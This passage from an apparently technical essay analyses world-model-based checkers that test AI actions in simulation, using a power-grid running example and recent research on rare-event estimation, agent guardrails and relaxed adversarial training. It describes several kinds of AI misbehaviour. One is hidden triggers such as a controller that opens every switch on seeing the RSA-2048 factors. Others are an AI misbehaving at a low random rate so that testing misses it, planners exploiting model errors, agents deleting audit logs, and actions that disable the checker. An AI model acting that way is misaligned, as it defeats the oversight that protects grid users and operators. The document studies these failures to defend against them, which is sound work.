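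- The first m trials are all safe exactly when r is the largest of m + 1 random numbers, which has probability 1/(m + 1).
- The first m + n trials are all safe with probability 1/(m + n + 1), for the same reason.
- Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that n further trials are safe after m safe ones, (m + 1)/(m + n + 1).

The chance of at least one failure in the n further trials is whatever remains:

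P(at least one failure) = n/(m + n + 1).

After a million safe tests, the risk is about 1 per cent over 10,000 real decisions and about 50 per cent over a million. At one decision every five minutes, ten power grids would need more than a million decisions a year. Keeping the risk at 1 per cent takes about 99 safe tests for every real decision.

Hubinger acknowledges that the uniform prior is pessimistic. It gives an untested controller a 50 per cent chance of failing its first trial, which no engineer would assume. But a similar result holds for an AI that wants to misbehave at least once in real use without doing so in testing, and can't tell the two apart. Its best plan is to misbehave at random at a carefully chosen low rate. Its chance of misbehaving in real use is then n/(m + n), almost the same as under the uniform prior.

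If serious harm takes two failures, each with a 1 per cent chance, the risk of harm falls to roughly 0.01 per cent (1 per cent squared). This holds only if the failures are independent, which is not true of the 400 substation programs, because they would all open their switches on the same Wednesday.

### A laboratory that simulates its users

OpenAI now runs a simulation of this general kind before it releases a chat model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply from each and had the new model write a new one. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and later compared the counts with what happened after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

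The typical forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have removed.

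They also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit of about 700,000 real replies to find it. The rule of three gives a threshold of 0.0004 per cent, or three expected cases. They used about 0.003 per cent, or some 20 expected cases, because they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a behaviour only after ten cases and they wanted to cover as many as ten new behaviours at once. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

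For coding agents, which run commands on a computer, the team needed something closer to a world model, because running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage they wanted to forecast. They used a second language model to predict what each command would return. With enough background information, its simulated runs fooled an AI judge 49.5 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be guessing. That is impressive, but the score measures how convincing the sampled runs are and isn't affected by an event missing from all of them.

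### Getting more from each rollout

When harm is rare but the simulator can produce it, some methods can estimate its probability with far fewer rollouts than ordinary sampling. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous futures more common in the simulation, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a severe storm hits the grid in one week out of 10,000. The checker puts a storm in half of its 1,000 rollouts, and 100 rollouts, all with storms, end in a blackout. Storms are 5,000 times too common, so each blackout counts as 1/5,000 of one. The estimate is 100/5,000 blackouts per 1,000 weeks, or one in 50,000 weeks. Ordinary sampling would produce one blackout per 50,000 rollouts on average.

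In general, let p(x) be the real probability of a future x and q(x) the probability that the altered simulator produces it. Let h(x) be 1 if x contains harm and 0 if it doesn't. With k rollouts x₁, …, xₖ from the altered simulator,

P(H) ≈ (1/k) × [h(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ)p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)].

The method has one strict requirement: q(x) must be above zero for every harmful future that can really happen.

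In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several language models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74 per cent at least once when it had 10,000 tries at each. The researchers then sampled from a version of each model that misbehaves more often and reweighted the answers to correct for the difference. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

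Another method, *multilevel splitting*, works towards the harm in stages. The checker keeps the tenth of its rollouts in which a power line gets hottest, generates variations on those, keeps the hottest tenth again, and so on. Four rounds reach conditions that occur in one future out of 10,000, and each round needs only a modest sample. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often 12 language models produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their probabilities apply to prompts generated by their own procedure and don't measure how often real users would see the behaviour.

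### Forecasting from near misses

Extrapolation can extend to harms more severe than any in the sample. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so a request can carry a measurable risk even if the model's first answer was harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this risk the request's *elicitation probability*. They wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of requests after testing at most 1,000.

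The researchers converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and looked at the ten highest scores in the test set. If S is the fraction of requests that score above a given level, then log S often falls almost linearly as that level rises. Fitting a line and extending it to S = 1/n gives a forecast of the highest score among n requests. Hydrologists use a similar method to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels.

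The main experiments covered requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Test sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 requests, and forecasts covered 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Across all settings, 72 per cent of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The line underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

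Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, and they never forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in scale. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) studied cases where the later requests include a rare kind that is missing from the test set. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, but a later set of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast was far too low. The forecasts were also too low for all eleven models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic.

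They addressed this by retraining the model until the forecast became accurate, which cut the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. But this training compares forecasts with results on large sets of prompts that include the rare attacks, so someone has to supply examples of those attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that even a better forecaster can't predict a model's worst failures from tests on everyday prompts if its behaviour on those prompts gives almost no information about how it handles unusual ones. The controller with the hidden rule about RSA-2048, for example, comes no closer to opening every switch in a bad storm than on a calm day, so its ten worst simulated weeks contain no evidence of the rule.

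### Rare is different from never sampled

A blackout that occurs in one in a million futures has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in three million rollouts. But the checker will not find the factors of RSA-2048 by random guessing, however long it runs. Even at a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang, the chance of having found one by now would be below 1 in 10²⁷⁴.

Importance sampling can't fix this. If the simulator never produces a future, q(x) is zero and there is nothing to reweight. With random primes, q(x) is above zero, but a successful guess would need a weight of around 10³⁰², and every sample anyone collects would miss that guess and give an estimate of zero. Making the correct digits more common in the simulation would require knowing them.

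A milder form of this failure already occurs in experiments. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that importance sampling beat both ordinary sampling and a method that extrapolates from a model's internal numbers. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so its estimate falls to zero. The true probabilities in that paper's tests were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

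Splitting fails for a different reason. It needs a measure of progress, such as the temperature of a power line, and guesses at the factors offer no useful one. If you divide RSA-2048 by almost any 309-digit number and round the result, the product of those two numbers will match RSA-2048 in roughly its first 300 digits, even though neither number need be close to a factor.

The limit of 0.03 per cent for controller B is correct, but it covers only futures without a forged command, so the real risk can still be 64 per cent. Hubinger's formula doesn't help either, because it assumes that tests and real uses come from the same distribution. The same post treats the RSA-2048 trigger as a separate and harder case.

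An event that never appears in the sample can still be common in reality, as the manufacturer's signed commands are. The surge from the home batteries is easier to deal with because, once a programmer has added it to the simulation, the only difficulty left is that it is rare, and all of these sampling methods work on rare events.

Recordings of real events can fill some of the gaps. A checker that replays the control centre's old messages can include a signed command without having the key, just as OpenAI's simulation can include anything that users have already typed. But a recording contains only what has already happened. The conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed date from August 2025 to March 2026, about six months before anyone published the factors of RSA-896.

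## What goes wrong when a planner relies on an inaccurate world model?

The 0.03 per cent limit for controller B also depends on the assumption that the world model gives every simulated step the right probabilities. Real models get them slightly wrong, and the errors can build up because each step of a rollout starts from the result of the previous one.

### How small errors add up

The *total variation distance* measures the model's error in one step. It is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of next states. If the model gives a power line a 1 per cent chance of failing in the next five minutes and the true chance is 1.1 per cent, the distance is at least 0.001.

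Suppose the distance is at most δ in every state. Imagine the real grid and a rollout running side by side from the same starting state. Mathematically, one can pair up their random events so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. The chance that they first part at any particular step is then at most δ, so the chance that they part somewhere within H steps is at most H × δ. Until they part, harm occurs in both or in neither. So

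P(real harm within H steps) ≤ P(simulated harm within H steps) + H × δ.

With δ = 0.001, the last term adds 5 percentage points at 50 steps, which is about four hours for the grid. At 1,000 steps, or three and a half days, it adds 100 points and the limit is useless. More rollouts improve only the estimate of simulated harm. Keeping the last term to 1 point over a week would require a δ of about 0.000005.

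The term H × δ is a little too large, because the two futures can diverge only once. The probability that they are still together after H steps is at least (1 − δ)ᴴ, so 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ can replace H × δ. At 1,000 steps, this lowers the term from 100 points to 63, which is hardly more useful.

Errors often fade. A model that overestimates demand at noon may still get the evening right, because demand follows a daily pattern. But the worst case can happen, as with controller B, where a forged command had a 5 per cent chance each year, or about one in two million in each five-minute step. A model that is perfect except that it never produces a forged command therefore has a δ of about 0.0000005. Over 20 years, 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ comes to 64 per cent, exactly the risk that the rollouts missed. Anyone comparing the model's predictions with real records step by step would need about 20 years of data to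 expect even one discrepancy.

Reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them, has a similar result called the *simulation lemma*. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits it to Kearns and Singh (2002). It concerns the *value* of a way of acting, which is the expected total reward when each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gets them right, a common form of the lemma is

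|value in the model − real value| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the error bound grows with its square because a longer horizon allows more errors and puts more reward at stake after each one. With δ = 0.001, the error is at most 9.9 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99, and at most 999 out of 1,000 when γ = 0.999. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) points out that in the usual proof, the total probability of error soon exceeds 1. Correcting this overcount reduces 999 to about 500. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), better analysis can't improve this dependence on the horizon, so any further progress has to come from training better models.

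### Measured accuracy over longer horizons

*WorldOracle* (2026) compares the predictions of robot world models with what real robots did. On one robot, the best model's score fell from 86.1 over the first 10 seconds to 63.4 over 120 seconds, and the other models ended between 26.7 and 35.1. One model held second place for the first minute but lost it by 70 seconds, so a short test would have ranked the models wrongly.

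Language models can also serve as world models for text-based tasks. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small one on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. It predicted the next state exactly 99.9 per cent of the time in a simulated household and 79 per cent of the time in a simulated online shop. To test longer rollouts, the researchers had seven AI agents carry out whole tasks inside the model, then replayed the same actions in the original environment. The replayed actions succeeded 96 per cent as often as the agents normally did in the household, but only 67 per cent as often in the shop.

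Many of the shop errors must have been harmless. If each one ruined the plan, even a five-step plan would work only 31 per cent of the time. The damaging errors came mostly from search results, which the model had to invent. When the rollout started from real search results, the figure for GPT-4o, one of the agents, rose from 56 per cent to nearly 100. The model had lacked information about the shop's stock, which a single real search provided.

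Better one-step predictions don't always lead to better plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a world model on a navigation task. Their one-step errors were 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116, where 1 is the error from assuming that nothing moves. On distant goals, with the longer of two time limits, planners using them succeeded 80, 14 and 26 per cent of the time, respectively. The two more accurate versions did worse than random actions. The versions also differed in how much context they used, and three versions are too few to show which difference mattered.

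### Why searching makes the errors worse

In the cases so far, the action was fixed before the model predicted its outcome. A planner instead compares many actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, which favours actions that the model overrates.

Suppose an AI designs 100 controllers, each of which would actually save a company €2 million a year. Its world model's estimates of the savings are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of €0.5 million. The design with the highest estimate will appear to save about €3.25 million. With 1,000 designs, the highest estimate will be about €3.6 million. The company still saves €2 million, so searching more designs only widens the gap between the estimated and actual savings.

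Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*, a result that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to Smith and Winkler (2006). Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

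Random errors of this kind do less harm than errors that the planner's search selects. The limit H × δ holds only if the model is accurate in every state, but a test on ordinary records measures its average accuracy. A planner that searches hard can find the few states where the model is badly wrong. If one unusual switching pattern makes the simulated lines carry twice their real capacity, almost no ordinary rollout will contain it, but a planner searching for cheap ways to deliver power may choose it every day.

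*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often this happens with planners that repeatedly generate action sequences and move towards those the model rates highest. Among problems that the planner had solved at some point during its search, the share in which its final plan failed ranged from 7 to 52 per cent. In these cases, the planner had replaced a working plan with one that only looked better. Limiting the size of the actions reduced the range to between 1 and 37 per cent.

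*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another when the real order is the reverse. The paper's main result is a general proof that this is essentially unavoidable when the planner has a large set of options. Under a looser definition that tolerates some exploitation, the paper derives a "safe horizon" within which a planner can avoid the problem.

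### Penalising plans where the model is uncertain

The usual remedy is to make the planner avoid situations that the model doesn't know well. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, established it for systems that learn from a fixed set of records. As Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, summarises them, MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. MOReL divides states into known and unknown, and ends a rollout with a penalty when it enters an unknown one. In MOPO's version, the planner maximises

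predicted reward − λ × u,

where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

One way to estimate u is to train several models on the same records and measure how much their predictions differ. Suppose the grid operator trains five. Their predictions will be similar for a mild Tuesday, because the records contain hundreds of days like it. Their predictions may differ widely for the switching pattern that seems to double a line's capacity, because the records don't show what it does. The penalty then makes the planner less likely to choose that pattern.

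It does not help with forged commands. None of the five models was trained on one, so all five make the same prediction, an uneventful night, and u is close to zero.

The penalty may still catch some actions that create vulnerable states, in which an event that can't be simulated would lead to harm the checker no longer prevents. For example, programs at 400 substations would be new to the grid, and the five models might disagree about their everyday effects. Controller B is harder to catch because on most days it behaves like any other controller, only faster. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) surveys several ways of limiting world-model errors and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

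### Agents that predict before they act

Researchers have built checkers of roughly this kind for language model agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that unintentionally cause harm later. In one case, an agent setting up a programming project changes the version of the Python language that the whole computer relies on. The project now runs, but other services break, and the owner may have to reinstall the system. Another example is an agent that tidies up by deleting logs that a future audit will need.

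The guardrail gives a second language model the proposed action, the current state of the screen and a list of safety rules. The second model predicts the action's immediate result and likely long-term effects, and names any rules it would break. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation and tries again. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of tasks in which it kept to the rules, whether or not it finished them, rose from 87 to 99 per cent on one benchmark and from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent on another. The share it finished while keeping to the rules rose from 22 to 34 per cent on the first and from 51.2 to 96.4 per cent on the second, partly because the explanations helped it plan.

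Chen and colleagues avoid step-by-step rollouts, which they consider unreliable over long periods. Their model can predict that deleting the logs will make an audit impossible without simulating the audit. This is an advantage over Gao's checker, since a general description of an event can sometimes be used instead of a simulation. The approach works only for dangers that the rules or the model's general knowledge cover. The evidence on delayed harm is also limited. Compliance on those tasks rose from 93.2 to 100 per cent, apparently a difference of three tasks out of 44. A simple safety instruction to the agent also achieved 100 per cent compliance, but with that instruction the agent finished only 2.3 per cent of the tasks.

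A broader test gave less encouraging results. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran four agents on office-type workflows and simulated household tasks. The agents worked without predictions, with predictions they could request and were free to ignore, or with a guardrail that blocked actions it predicted to be risky. The table gives a score out of 100 for following the rules in the workflows and the percentage of household tasks completed with confirmed safety.

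| Agent | Workflows: no prediction | Workflows: optional advice | Workflows: blocking | Household: no prediction | Household: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

Blocking improved every agent's score in the workflows, but in the household it raised safe success only for Gemini. Blocking also used about six times as much text processing in the workflows and three times as much in the household.

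Zhao and colleagues tested how well seven models predict the risk of actions up to six steps ahead. Several detected a much smaller share of the risky actions at later steps than at the first, though their overall accuracy hardly changed. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects risk because most actions are harmless. If five actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 95 per cent of the time.

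Zhao and colleagues also tampered with the predictions by replacing the explanations with irrelevant text, which raised Qwen's workflow score by another 3.5 points. They take this as a sign that the agent wasn't really using the predictions. But the guardrail still had its original verdict on each action, so it could still block the right ones. In a more telling test, they reversed the verdicts as well, and Qwen scored 90.1 for keeping to the rules but only 13.7 for completing its tasks. A guardrail that blocks the wrong actions can still produce a high safety score if the agent gets almost nothing done.

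In another condition, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and observed the result. With this exact one-step check, Qwen scored 84.7, about the same as its 85.1 with the learned model. Predicting the next step more accurately would therefore have helped little here, because violations still occurred later in the task.

Even an accurate simulator doesn't necessarily help an agent. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact simulator for four kinds of game and robot task. Average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six models and rose by 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Requiring the agents to simulate before acting made performance even worse. Many got stuck simulating and replanning without making progress. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and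 the small gains for the best of them suggest that more capable agents may use a simulator better.

Checking just before an irreversible step is more promising. Li and colleagues let agents in the online shop simulate the checkout before buying, because a purchase ended the task. All seven agents succeeded more often when allowed up to two simulated checkouts. GPT-4-turbo improved most, with its success rate rising from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent, but the rate was only 25.6 per cent when it was allowed up to 50 simulations. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks lead the agent into situations unlike those in the model's training.

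Repeated attempts also give a faulty checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each bad purchase independently has a 10 per cent chance of being approved. An agent that keeps proposing bad purchases has a 19 per cent chance of getting one approved within two attempts, and a 99.5 per cent chance within 50. The designers of a grid checker should therefore limit how often the AI can revise and resubmit a plan.

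### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

The AI that proposes an action may know more about the world than the checker does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this knowledge has to exist in some form if the AI is capable enough. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each with up to n stages. Its success rate on every goal is at least 1 − f times the best possible rate. For any such agent, the way it chooses actions is enough to work out the probability P of each transition in its environment, with an error of at most

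√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))).

The proof involves giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and many such choices together narrow down the probability. The method doesn't require access to the agent's internals. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, it recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal length.

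The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action, because they can perform their task perfectly without any world model. The original proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that observe only part of it.

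The designers could therefore extract the AI's own world model and use it for the checker's rollouts, but the guarantee of its accuracy is weak for rare events. Suppose an agent handles goals of 101 stages at least half as well as possible (n = 101 and f = 0.5). The error is at most 10 percentage points for a transition with a probability of 50 per cent, but it can be 200 in a million for a transition with a probability of one in a million. The agent may behave as if the rare event were impossible and still be as capable as the theorem requires.

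### Can an AI reach a vulnerable state by accident?

An AI that is trying to defeat the checker would look for vulnerable states. Gao also considered a *weak optimiser*, which picks the best of a modest number of options and doesn't search hard for ways around the checker. For example, it might generate 100 possible actions and choose the one scored highest by a *value model*, a program that predicts how good each action's results will be. Gao originally argued that if vulnerable states are common enough, a weak optimiser will probably end up in one without trying to, and its own predictions might not show this.

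Gao later withdrew this argument. To choose well among 100 actions, the value model has to predict their consequences. Gao now thinks it is difficult or impossible to steer reliably towards vulnerable states without some model of which actions lead to them. If the AI has such a model, the problem is again how to get the AI to report the information in that model.

The retraction is right about steering, but an accident can happen without it. The value model can rank controller B first simply because it predicts that faster repairs save €2 million a year. It doesn't need to represent forged commands, and under Richens and colleagues' theorem even a very capable agent can ignore events that rare. Suppose 5 per cent of the actions an AI considers would make the world vulnerable, and an action's score is unrelated to whether it would do so. The chosen action then has a 5 per cent chance of making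 the world vulnerable, whether the AI picks the best of ten or the best of 1,000. After 20 independent choices, the chance of at least one vulnerable state is 64 per cent.

So the original conclusion can still hold, depending on how common vulnerable states are. Gao expects them to be more common when the world model is less accurate. This follows if "less accurate" means that the model leaves out more kinds of event, since each omitted kind can only add to the states in which something would go wrong. It doesn't follow if the model is less accurate only because it forecasts the wind badly.

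Gao expects accidents mainly because building a second AI is useful for almost any large task. For example, the first AI might build one to manage the substations and fail to give it the intended aims. If the fault appears only after an event such as the publication of the factors of RSA-2048, the second AI will behave well in every rollout.

Each part of this is plausible, but the last requires an unusual fault. Most mistakes in a substation program would show up in some simulated storm. A fault can escape every rollout only if it depends on something the model can't produce, and it matters only if it then does serious harm. Unfamiliar but valid signed commands are a more realistic trigger than the factors of RSA-2048, because the second AI may never have been trained on them and so might either ignore them or open a switch. How often such gaps lead to disaster is an empirical question that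 Chen and colleagues' examples don't answer, since a good simulation could have predicted the broken Python installation.

Gao also suggests that effective actions tend to weaken the checker, because the checker greatly limits what an AI can do. If so, actions that leave the checker vulnerable would score higher than others, and even a weak search would favour them. Suppose again that 5 per cent of the options create a vulnerable state, but that their scores follow the same bell curve as the others, shifted up by one standard deviation. The best of ten options then creates a vulnerable state about 15 per cent of the time, the best of 100 about 32 per cent, and the best of 1,000 about 50 per cent.

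The experiments on guardrails give mixed evidence about that advantage. In Zhao and colleagues' workflows, blocking lowered GLM's task completion from 85.7 to 77.3, so an AI scored on completion would have gained by avoiding it. Blocking made almost no difference to Gemini's task completion. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents completed more tasks with the guardrail than without it, so an AI scored on completion would have had a reason to keep it.

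A grid operator could measure the advantage directly by comparing the predicted savings of controllers that wait for approval with those of controllers that don't. If the controllers that don't wait have higher predicted savings, considering ten designs instead of 1,000 would reduce the risk in the example from 50 to 15 per cent, and even choosing a design at random would leave it at 5 per cent.

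## Can a checker test for the event with a stand-in?

Considering fewer designs makes a vulnerable state less likely, but the grid operator still wouldn't know which designs are dangerous. To identify them, the checker would have to test what each design does when someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, and it can't produce those factors. Gao considered a test that replaces the factors with something easier to simulate.

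The test is deliberately inexact. If the AI proposes removing the checker, the designers should refuse because the AI could then do harm with nothing to stop it, even if this particular AI would do nothing on seeing the factors.

### The "chariots chariots" test

Everything in the test happens inside the simulation.

1. The designers replace the AI with a dummy that does nothing until it reads the words "chariots chariots", and then tries to open every switch in the grid. A simulated copy of the checker reviews the dummy's commands.
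2. They carry out the AI's proposed action.
3. They send the dummy a message containing "chariots chariots".
4. They see whether the simulated checker still blocks the dummy's command.

Gao's own dummy tries to kill everyone, but one that tries to black out a city tests the same thing.

In ordinary rollouts, removing the checker looked better because the controller could then reroute power two minutes sooner. In the new test, the dummy reads the message and sends its command, and the simulated city loses power. This lets the designers find a reason to refuse the removal without factoring anything.

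The designers learn something from a blocked command only if the dummy would otherwise have caused the blackout. They should therefore run the test once with the simulated checker switched off, to make sure the blackout happens. The test also takes a lot of compute, because the simulated checker needs rollouts of its own to judge the dummy's command. If each review takes 100 rollouts and the designers try 100 different futures, they need 10,000 of these inner rollouts. The simulated checker can't run the "chariots chariots" test itself, because it would then need a third checker inside it, then a fourth, and so on.

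If the dummy's command is blocked, the action has left the checker working, at least for that command. Suppose the grid accepts commands in 50 formats, and an upgrade proposed by the AI accidentally lets one of them skip the review. A dummy that uses one format at random has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the bug, so the designers should try all 50. They should also pick a new string for each test, because an AI that knew the string could write an upgrade that is strict only when that string appears.

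The test would still miss one kind of damage to the checker. The upgrade might make the checker approve everything once the factors of RSA-2048 appear in the news feed. The checker would then block every dummy in the simulation, because the factors never appear there. The designers can avoid most of this risk by not letting the AI change the checker's code.

### A machine outside the checker

Gao's counterexample works even if nobody tampers with the checker. The AI proposes building a complicated machine that people don't understand. The world model can simulate the machine on ordinary days but not after the factors appear, when the machine might do something terrible.

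The programs at the 400 substations could be such a machine. Suppose the AI trains a neural network for them instead of writing readable code, and the network opens the switches when it receives the factors. In the test, the dummy reads "chariots chariots", the simulated checker blocks its command, and the substations carry on as normal, so the action passes. When a mathematician publishes the real factors, the substations black out the city even though the checker works perfectly, because their commands never go through it.

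Designers can test more effectively if they can read the programs. A programmer who finds RSA-2048 in the code can replace it with 3233 in the simulated copy and send the substations its factors, 53 and 61. The switches then open, and the rollout shows the blackout. The same method works on controller B, which carries out any command with the manufacturer's signature. The designers create their own key, make the simulated controller accept it in place of the manufacturer's, and sign the command "open every switch". The simulated controller carries out the command, which reveals a danger that 10,000 ordinary rollouts missed.

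Both substitutions depend on knowing which part of the program the real event would affect. In a large neural network, people may be unable to find the number to replace. If a controller contains instructions encrypted with RSA-2048, replacing the number just leaves the controller unable to decrypt them.

The designers could also show the machine a real event of a similar kind. A simulated message with the factors of RSA-896 would expose a machine that reacts to the factors of any RSA challenge number, but not one that reacts only to those of RSA-2048.

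A machine that checks the multiplication carelessly is easier to expose. A little arithmetic is enough to find two 309-digit numbers whose product matches RSA-2048 in its first 280 digits and last 20. A neural network that multiplies only roughly might accept them as the factors, and testers would then see in the simulation what it does next.

Gao sees two responses to the machine and thinks both have unacceptable drawbacks. People could insist on understanding everything the AI builds, but each project would have to wait until the science was advanced enough. Or they could require everything the AI builds to submit its own actions to the checker. Gao thinks this would make the AI useless, because any change to the real world might lead to something going wrong after the factors appear.

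That seems too strong for a power grid. Controller A submits every switching operation to the checker and still does useful work. A concrete foundation can't submit anything, but engineers know that concrete doesn't react to numbers in the news. The hard cases are machines that people don't understand and that can't wait for approval, such as a neural network that has to run a substation when its connection is down.

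### Describing the event instead of producing it

An older idea, *relaxed adversarial training*, doesn't use a stand-in. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary succeeds only by producing an actual input that makes the AI misbehave, so it can't catch the AI in Christiano's example, which misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

Christiano proposed letting the adversary submit a description of an input, which he calls a *pseudo-input*, instead of the input itself. For example, it could submit "an input containing the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. The adversary wins if an overseer judges that the AI would behave unacceptably in the situation described.

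*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes two conditions that Christiano set for this to work. It should still be fairly easy for an AI to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input. If the AI behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary should be able to find that pseudo-input easily.

These conditions conflict if the adversary can use any description. It could win against every controller, including harmless ones, by describing "a message that makes the controller black out the city", because the description includes the bad behaviour. Christiano therefore wanted to allow descriptions such as "an input that contains X" and rule out ones that include the AI's harmful reaction.

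### Weighting each description by its probability

Hubinger doubted that such a rule would be natural to apply, and replaced it with probabilities. Let α stand for a pseudo-input. The chance that the AI behaves unacceptably in deployment is then approximately

the largest value of P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α) over all pseudo-inputs α.

The first factor is the chance that a situation fitting the description will arise, and the second is the chance that the AI will behave unacceptably in that situation. In training, the adversary proposes one pseudo-input, the overseer estimates both factors, and the developers penalise the AI by their product.

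Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the controller will receive the factors of RSA-2048 within ten years. If the controller would certainly open the switches on seeing them, the penalty is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If the controller is harmless, the penalty is 0.05 × 0 = 0. The description that wins against every controller is no longer a problem either. No real message would make a harmless controller black out the city, so P(α) is zero. But the overseer now has to work out whether such a message exists, which may be as hard as the original problem.

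The formula can underestimate the risk. For any α, the product is the probability that α occurs *and* the AI behaves unacceptably, so it can't exceed the total probability of unacceptable behaviour. It equals the total only if α covers every situation in which the AI would misbehave. If a controller has ten triggers for unacceptable behaviour, each with a 1 per cent chance, and no two ever occur together, the total risk is 10 per cent. An adversary that names one trigger at a time finds a risk of only 1 per cent.

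Still, the method addresses the main gap in the rollouts, which give no information about P(H | E), the probability of harm if the event happens. An overseer can estimate this probability by studying how the controller works, without producing the event. For controller B, an engineer only needs to see that it obeys any command with a valid signature.

A probability may seem odd here, since the controller's code and the rules of arithmetic already determine what the controller would do with the factors. Hubinger suggests asking the overseer to price a bet instead. The bet pays $1 if the factors appear and the controller misbehaves, and refunds its price if the factors never appear. An overseer who would pay up to 90 cents for it is treating P(unacceptable behaviour | α) as 0.9.

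### Impossible triggers and harmless AIs

Some descriptions fit nothing that could exist. In 2019, Hubinger gave the example of an AI that misbehaves when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew then whether a proof was possible.

The trigger has existed since 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checkers had accepted it.

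An adversary that had to prove its trigger was possible would have failed in 2019, and the developers would have released a dangerous AI. With Hubinger's weighting, the adversary doesn't have to prove this. An overseer who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a proof appearing while the AI was in use would have set the penalty at 0.1. For the AI that waits for an all-zero SHA-512 hash, the penalty is close to zero, as it should be, because known methods give nobody a realistic chance of finding an input that produces one.

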